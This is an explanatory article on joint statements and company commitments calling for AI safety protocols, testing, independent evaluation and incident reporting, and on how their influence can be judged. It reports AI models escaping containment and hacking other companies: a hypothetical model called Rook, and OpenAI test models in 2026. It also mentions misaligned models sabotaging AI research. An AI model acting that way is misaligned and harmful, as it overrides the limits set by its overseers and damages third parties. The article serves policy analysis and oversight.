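# Joint statements calling for AI safety protocols, testing, independent evaluation and incident reporting

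## What the statements ask for and how their effect can be judged

Joint statements on AI safety are public texts in which people or organisations ask for checks on the development of artificial intelligence, or promise to accept them. The most familiar form is the open letter. Such texts have been a regular part of AI politics since March 2023, when researchers and public figures called for a pause in training the largest models. By the autumn of 2026, heads of government and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed texts of their own. Most of these texts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories worry that such a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or could act in ways its makers did not intend and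 cannot stop.

Who signs a statement matters because signatories have different powers. Researchers who sign an open letter can only make requests. Employees of AI companies also make requests, but they know the work from the inside and their employers need them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems are used to develop the next AI systems with decreasing human involvement. Companies can make promises, as sixteen did in eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. Governments can issue declarations and could later pass laws, but a declaration alone does not require companies to do anything.

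The kinds of statement overlap somewhat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A chief executive who asks a government for a rule could often adopt much of it without waiting for the government.

### The five demands

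Five demands recur across the statements. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by heads of state and government, makes all five. The President of the Republic of Finland published it that September.

A safety protocol, which companies often call a safety framework, is a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for, what result triggers which safeguard, and who decides. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the purpose is to keep the risks of development and deployment "at an acceptable level". Anthropic (2026) describes its own protocol, first written in September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments: if a model passes a stated level of ability (a capability threshold), such as biological knowledge that could assist in making a weapon, the company must bring in stricter safeguards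 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Setting these conditions in advance is meant to prevent a company from having to decide what would make it stop when it has already set a launch date and spent the money.

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before the developer releases or uses it. Developers need such tests because they cannot infer a model's abilities from its design. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains that risk assessment lowers the chance that a deployed model has unknown dangerous capabilities. Discovering some of these capabilities after deployment is too late, because it is hard to prevent misuse of a released model or keep its capabilities from spreading. However, "before deployment" is ambiguous. Developers often use a model inside the company well before any public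 release, and a test scheduled for the week of the launch does nothing about the risks of that internal use.

Independent evaluation is assessment by evaluators whom the developer does not own or govern and whose findings it does not control. Without it, the developer assesses its own work and has a strong incentive to stop looking for problems once the results are good. Evaluators' access varies widely. Some get a few days with a nearly finished model, while embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff.

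Serious-incident reporting covers events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes its limits. If a company keeps such an event to itself, its rivals may repeat the mistake and regulators may learn of the danger late or never. It is hard to define which events must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the term "critical safety incident" in a proposed US federal framework with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. It noted that four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

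International coordination means common standards, shared information and, in the stronger versions, an institution that can verify what developers do in different countries. It addresses the concern that caution in one country would only let another take the lead.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a hypothetical company, Corvid, plans to train a new model, Rook. Before training starts, Corvid's safety staff write the protocol and a named executive signs it. If Rook can give a novice real help in growing a pathogen, Corvid must filter users' inputs and Rook's outputs, and secure the model's weights more tightly. If it can't do so in time, it must halt development and deployment. METR found conditions for halting both in the real company policies it compared, along with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

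Corvid's staff then test Rook partway through training, and the result is unclear, as is usual. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human participants might settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. A protocol therefore needs a rule for unclear results as well as bad ones. When results have been unclear, Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards.

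Next, Corvid's engineers want Rook to write code for its successor. Corvid has not released the model to the public, so any danger at this stage comes from internal deployment. During a test of its hacking skills, Rook escapes containment, the sealed environment in which it runs, and enters another firm's server. Under the reporting demand, Corvid's security team writes up the event, a government office receives the report, and other developers hear of the flaw before their own models find it. A reporting duty limited to released products would not cover this incident.

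Before release, outside evaluators get access to Rook and look for problems that Corvid missed. In the United States they might work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office to which companies voluntarily submit models. Third Way's 2026 think-tank memo, *Check Before Launch*, puts the office's budget at $15 million and notes that a company can withdraw at any time. Evaluators embedded at Corvid would have started much earlier and could have seen the escape as it happened. Finally, Corvid might delay Rook by two months for repairs while a rival abroad releases a similar model without making them. Corvid's staff can't prevent that. Governments would have to agree on a standard and a way to check that companies meet it.

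### Why a company may want a rule that it will not adopt alone

Companies so often ask for rules they do not yet follow because of delays like Corvid's two lost months. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) models the problem as a game between two companies, A and B, each of which either develops responsibly or does not. The paper uses letters for the payoffs, so the numbers below are illustrative. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

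| | B tests in full | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests in full | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cutting tests whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B tests in full and 1 instead of 0 if B cuts. The same is true for B, so both cut and get 1 when both could have had 3. If a law takes 2 points from any company that cuts, cutting yields 2 when the other company tests in full and −1 when it cuts. Testing in full still yields 3 and 0, so both companies do it and get 3. A company that lobbies for this law while refusing to test in full on its own is therefore being consistent.

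Anthropic has made this argument about its own conduct. The first version of its protocol committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It describes this change as "driven by a collective action problem", in which the world might be less safe if one careful developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards.

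The argument holds only if speed is worth a great deal, and Askell and colleagues grant that coming second is sometimes better. The table also treats the companies as equals, which they are not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that when Amodei called for a slower pace, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company may favor a rule that slows everyone because it fears an accident or because it wants to stay ahead, and outsiders can't tell which from the payoffs.

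A joint statement without penalties doesn't change the payoffs, but it may change what each company expects the other to do. Let *p* be company A's estimate of the probability that company B will test in full. Askell and colleagues assume that A cooperates when cooperating has the higher expected payoff. With the numbers in the table, testing yields 3*p* and cutting yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so A does better to cut however much it trusts B. If the payoff for cutting alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers would leave or because A's own managers fear an accident, cutting yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, and A does better to test when *p* exceeds one half. Two companies that would both prefer to test may then both cut because each expects the other to. If a joint statement raised each company's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, both would switch from cutting to testing.

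It is an open question which game the companies are in. Repeated dealings make the harsher game more like the milder one, because a company that cheats now can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress has the opposite effect, since it makes the race more like a single round.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that each signatory knows what the others think, and knows that the others have learned this too.

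How much a rival can learn from a signature depends on the statement's wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised the drafters for asking only for preparations to slow down and leaving out the full extent of the feared dangers, so that people with quite different views could sign. The letter says less as a result. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. A rival can infer from his signature that he wants the tools for slowing down to exist, but can learn very little about whether he would use them.

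### From request to law

A demand can stop at any of five points on the way from a wish to an obligation:

1. Asked: signatories have put the demand in a public text.
2. Promised: someone with the power to meet it has publicly undertaken to do so.
3. Done: the company has acted, by its own account or on other public evidence.
4. Checked by outsiders: independent people have confirmed the action from more than the company's own documents.
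5. Required by law: a company that fails to act breaks the law.

The gap between the second and third points can be wide. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Half of the companies showed evidence that they had outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses ("external red-teaming"), but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of tests that covered every risk named in the commitments.

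A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-made audio and images was 92.2%, largely because companies that make neither passed automatically. Wang and colleagues are outsiders, but they worked only from the companies' own publications, so the fourth point remains open.

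Embedded evaluation shows how quickly a company can begin to act on a demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to it in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that legislation include them. Only the evaluators can independently confirm the company's account of that work.

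Demands can also skip points or go backwards. A legislature may impose a duty that no company promised to meet, and Anthropic rewrote its earlier commitment before reaching the higher thresholds. The last two points matter because competitors keep some joint promises better than others. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

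### Whether a statement caused the change

If a company publishes a safety protocol three months after researchers asked for one, the request may not be the cause. The company may have already planned to publish it, a government may have pressed it privately, or an accident may have alarmed its managers. Reactions to an employees' statement in the summer of 2026 were similarly hard to attribute. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development. But a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped and hacked another company, and Altman linked his change of tone to the escape.

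Explicit citations are the easiest evidence of a statement's effect to find, but a writer can cite a statement without being persuaded by it. Amodei's September essay links to the 2023 pause letter only to say that the idea "made little sense back then". The essay also takes the phrase in its title from the employees' statement, which it links to, but the two reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind are the speed of automated AI research and the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

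Shared wording is better evidence that someone drafting one statement had read another. The employees began a sentence with "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large", and two months later the heads of government began one with nearly the same words. Someone who drafted the later statement had very probably read the earlier one. The shared wording doesn't show whether the leaders would have taken a different position without it.

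Participants can say what influenced them, but they have an interest in protecting their reputations. Anthropic claims that its protocol encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and that the principles behind such protocols helped to inform laws in California and New York. The timing fits this claim, but it also fits METR's account that it introduced the concept in 2023, so all three companies may have been responding to METR's proposal. Amodei also describes influencing other companies without a public statement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then take an interest in the practice.

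The most useful evidence would compare firms that signed with firms that did not, before and after the date of signing. Wang and colleagues had no such comparison, but they found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that followed in September. They suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies signed because of how they already behaved, and the higher scores are not an effect of signing. A control group would be hard to assemble because there are few frontier developers and most of the large ones have signed. Wang and colleagues suggest an easier approach, in which companies report six months after signing what they did about each commitment and whether this differed from what they would have done anyway.

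## 2017 to 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

Researchers signed a joint text on AI safety six years before the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements about how people should develop AI. AI leaders and scholars agreed on them at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference.

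The principles outline some of the later demands. They call for developers to cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" and for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. But they don't specify who must act, by when, or how to check compliance, so a developer could sign them without changing anything. They had 5,720 signatures by April 2026.

### What the pause letter asked for

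The Future of Life Institute was much more specific in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other AI experts, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

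The letter opens by complaining that AI companies are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argues that this point has come.

The pause letter's central request was that all AI developers immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If developers could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Research on smaller systems and the use of models already on the market could continue.

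The letter did not make clear which systems the pause would cover, as Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute answered that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. That would work in principle, but the letter specified no threshold, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took. The letter also gave no test for when the pause should end.

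Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write and adopt "a set of shared safety protocols", which outside experts would audit and oversee. This was a stronger demand than asking each company for its own protocol, because all developers would have followed the same rules, outsiders would have helped to write them, and other outsiders would have checked compliance. Systems that followed the rules had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. In support, a footnote cites an international principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier standard to meet.

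The last set of requests concerned government. The drafters wanted developers to work with policymakers on seven things:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
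- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The list does not include a duty to report serious incidents. It also does not include an international body, although a pause that covered every key actor would have required countries to agree.

### Signatures, real and false

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put the figure above 2,000 by the end of that week. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gives more than 30,000, and Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, give more than 50,000 for May. The institute's counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026. Vice reported that the institute had stopped displaying new names while it verified them, so the figure of more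 than 50,000 may include signatures that the institute never confirmed.

Early versions of the pause letter's list of signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, China's president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, none of whom had signed. An officer of the Future of Life Institute confirmed in Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and said that the institute had tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then appeared again. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, which let others add names maliciously. False names are especially damaging to an open letter because the signatures are most of its evidence, and Altman's would have meant that the head of the leading developer was asking his own company to stop.

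Some of the real signatories had reservations. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but Vice found nobody from OpenAI on the list.

### Why people signed a request they did not expect anyone to grant

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke with 21 signatories. They wrote their paper for a course, and it did not go through peer review.

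Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement, backed by people from industry, that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Others talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Only a few shared the letter's focus on human extinction. One of them, James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

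The interviewees all wanted slower development, but they hoped to reach different audiences. Some wanted regulators to act, some wanted the public to pay attention, and some were thinking of the developers themselves. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". A manager who wants to delay a model for more tests can point to a thousand experts who asked for delay, so caution looks less like weakness to investors. Reiner thought companies had slowed down somewhat, though he added that it was impossible to know.

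The sample can't show what tens of thousands of signatories thought. It leans towards MIT and people willing to talk. Most of the dated interviews took place in late April and early May, after a month had passed without a pause, when it was easy to say that one had never expected it. Even so, the answers give reason not to treat the number of signatures as the number of people who wanted the pause, since many signed to be heard on something else.

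### A statement that named no measure

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text on 30 May 2023. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not specify who should mitigate the risk, or how.

The organisers left this out deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Every measure in a joint text gives somebody a reason not to sign. Altman, for example, had already called for government licences for makers of the largest models and for an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, so he agreed with much of what the pause letter asked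 of governments. But he had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023) and did not sign it, though he did sign the one-sentence statement.

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed the extinction statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer. More than 350 people had signed on the day of publication, 38 of them from Google DeepMind, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. Two months earlier, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected a voluntary pause, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*. Meta's leaders signed neither text. The organisers avoided the pause letter's problem with false names by verifying each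 signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

A less flattering explanation for the longer list of executives is that signing the extinction statement required nothing of their companies. A chief executive who signed the pause letter would have had to stop a training run or explain why not. The statement's wording also avoided the disagreement about remedies, and the signatures alone do not show which of these mattered more to the executives.

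One aim of the statement, according to the text above it, was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the field had voiced such worries only in private, and that colleagues wrongly believed there were just a handful of them. A statement can correct that belief without proposing any measures, but a company can't learn from it whether another company will test its models properly.

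### Objections to the two texts

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, called the six-month moratorium a terrible idea in posts on Twitter that March. He argued that better models would help people in education and health care. He also thought that only governments could stop every team from building larger models, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be bad policy. The letter's drafters also wrote that governments might be needed, but they disagreed with Ng about whether a government could use that power sensibly.

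The Future of Life Institute responded to a related worry, that other countries would catch up during the pause, by saying that six months was too short. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for the pause, because the institute conceded in the same document that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Six months was probably not enough time for the companies taking part to write and adopt shared protocols, and a longer pause would have given outsiders time to catch up.

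Researchers whose work the letter cited raised a different objection. The first reference in its notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of ever larger language models. In a joint statement quoted by Fox Business, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Bender complained that the harms in their paper were about power in few hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to nature and to the supply of reliable information, and had never been about AI that is "too powerful". The four attribute these harms to what people and companies do with AI, so the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability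 and exploitative labour practices. Gebru added that a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 did nothing about GPT-4 itself.

The Future of Life Institute answered that it also cared about present harms, including discrimination and misinformation, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Hendrycks replied similarly about the extinction statement, saying that society can manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" and still prepare for later ones. The two concerns are compatible in principle, but the critics were worried about which would get the attention in practice.

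They also suspected that the warnings were good advertising, because investors may take the claim that a product could end the world as a sign that it is very powerful. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported this charge against the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, had made a similar one against the pause letter. He expected exaggerated fears to lead companies to lock down their models, making real security problems harder for outsiders to study.

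The advertising charge fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, since the heads of the leading companies signed only the statement, which did not require them to do anything. But the charge needs evidence that talk of extinction brought in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which the success of ChatGPT drew investment into AI and the faster development then led more people to worry and warn about extinction.

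### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The claim about attention is easier to test, at least for individuals. If concern about AI were a fixed quantity, people who read about extinction would worry less about bias or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter, and in the third experiment they rated all three.

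Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

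In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this result just missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but their paper's title makes a stronger claim.

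The experiments measured individuals' opinions minutes after they read five headlines. Critics of the open letters were at least as worried about institutions, such as a regulator with ten staff or a fund with a fixed budget, which do have to choose between priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. A test would have to track budgets and staff time before and after the two texts appeared.

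### What followed

No developer paused in response to the letter. The explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that research continued, and by July Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, according to Fortune (2023). He said its purpose included preventing human extinction, but his decision still illustrates the problem with a pause that only some developers observe, since even a signatory may prefer to compete.

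The letter's request for protocols and outside checks lasted longer than its call for a pause. In July 2023, companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their systems, and in September 2026, heads of government signed a statement asking for both protocols and independent evaluation. A likely reason is that a company can adopt a protocol on its own and keep developing, while a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. But companies dropped much of the original request. They wrote separate protocols instead of a shared one, and they did not adopt proof beyond a reasonable doubt as their standard. These protocols may not even derive from the letter, because METR traces the idea to its own proposal of the same year.

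The two texts more plausibly influenced what governments discussed, but the evidence is uneven. The Future of Life Institute wrote that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. This is the institute's account of its own influence. The states had already adopted AI ethics principles in 2021, so the letter could have added urgency to that work but did not start it.

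The extinction statement also came too late to have caused some of the political activity on AI in 2023. Earlier in May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris, and Altman had then asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. European legislators already expected to approve the AI Act later in the year. The pause letter came before the meetings in Washington and may have contributed to them, but so may the millions of people who had started using chatbots that winter.

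The evidence of influence is stronger for extinction as a subject in its own right. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the Parliament that September. Her speech is good evidence of the statement's effect on the agenda, since raising a subject in parliament is one way to put it on the agenda. The statement gave leaders a sentence to quote and a list of signatories to cite in its defence. Neither the statement nor the pause letter can be credited with governments' wider interest in regulating AI.

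Legislators did not necessarily agree on how much priority the issue deserved, even once it was on the agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords later called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the Lords committee would not rule out catastrophic risks, and it noted that there were no early-warning indicators for them.

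## 2023 to 2024: companies promise written safety protocols

Four months after the pause letter, the White House persuaded AI companies to make much milder promises. On 21 July 2023 it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

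In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias
2. work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards
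3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images
6. publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

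The companies promised to run tests and issue reports, but not to act on the results. A company could publish a finding that its model was capable of helping someone make a weapon, then release the model anyway, without breaking its promise. The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

In July, the promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leader could keep releasing models that the promises didn't cover. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House extended the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, according to Wang and colleagues. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody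 withdrew the companies' promises.

### What Seoul added

Companies first promised governments a written safety protocol in May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung, the South Korean company Naver, two Middle Eastern organisations (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the signatories. The British government added more names in February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The online reference Longterm Wiki gives a total of 20, including Nvidia.

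Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Unlike the White House commitments, these promises tied test results to consequences, though each company would choose its own thresholds.

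The signatories made weaker commitments on outside checks. They agreed to assess risks before deployment and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in their assessments, "if at all", so a company could keep this promise by saying that none had.

Signing required little change from the leading companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety protocols. Companies without protocols would have to do more to keep the promise.

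Some observers doubted from the start that voluntary promises would be enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four major developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their systems before deployment. According to Politico, three of them had not given that access by late April 2024. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

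### How a safety protocol works

A protocol begins with a list of risk areas. Companies usually choose areas where a new AI ability could lead to severe harm, such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation and also misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

For each area the company then sets a capability threshold. OpenAI has two levels, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one at the "Critical" level opens up new routes. These thresholds are described in words rather than set as test scores, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets them. Anthropic conceded that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological,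 radiological and nuclear weapons. Instead it kept a list of worrying abilities, which it shared only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute. There is good reason not to publish such a list, since it could help people make weapons, but the secrecy also prevents most outsiders from judging whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The company next tests the model to find the most it can do. Its staff must make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, for example by letting it reason step by step or by taking the best of several attempts. Otherwise they will underestimate what a determined user could achieve. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its protocol in October 2024, it reported that some of its tests had lacked these two techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, a delay that could be noticed because the protocol set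 a written deadline of three months. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It was free to change its own deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to apply the safeguards that the protocol specifies. Some of them limit what users can get from the model. Anthropic's plan for dangerous weapons had four layers:

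- checks on users who need looser restrictions, such as safety testers
- classifiers (separate AI models) that screen questions and answers as they appear and can block them
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a quick response when someone finds a new way around the restrictions

Other safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic planned to give staff only temporary access to the weights, and only with the approval of more than one person. METR found that in every policy it compared, developers promised stronger protection of the weights for more dangerous models.

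Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to go ahead. This decision is a weak point in several protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. At xAI, no procedure connects a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy, so even excellent tests might not affect that decision.

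In the last step, companies publish the test results, usually in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Outsiders rely heavily on these documents because they rarely see the tests themselves.

### One threshold in practice

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard the judgement can be. A model that does the work of AI researchers could speed up development beyond what people can supervise, and a misaligned one could sabotage the research. In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for this risk. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a misaligned model and explaining what the company had done about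 them.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company had prepared for this problem when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Anthropic therefore did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This was a cautious way to handle doubt, but the decision still rested on the judgement of the company that wanted to release the model.

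Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole protocol with version 3.0, which set the threshold for AI research at the point when AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall speed at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April, in version 3.1.

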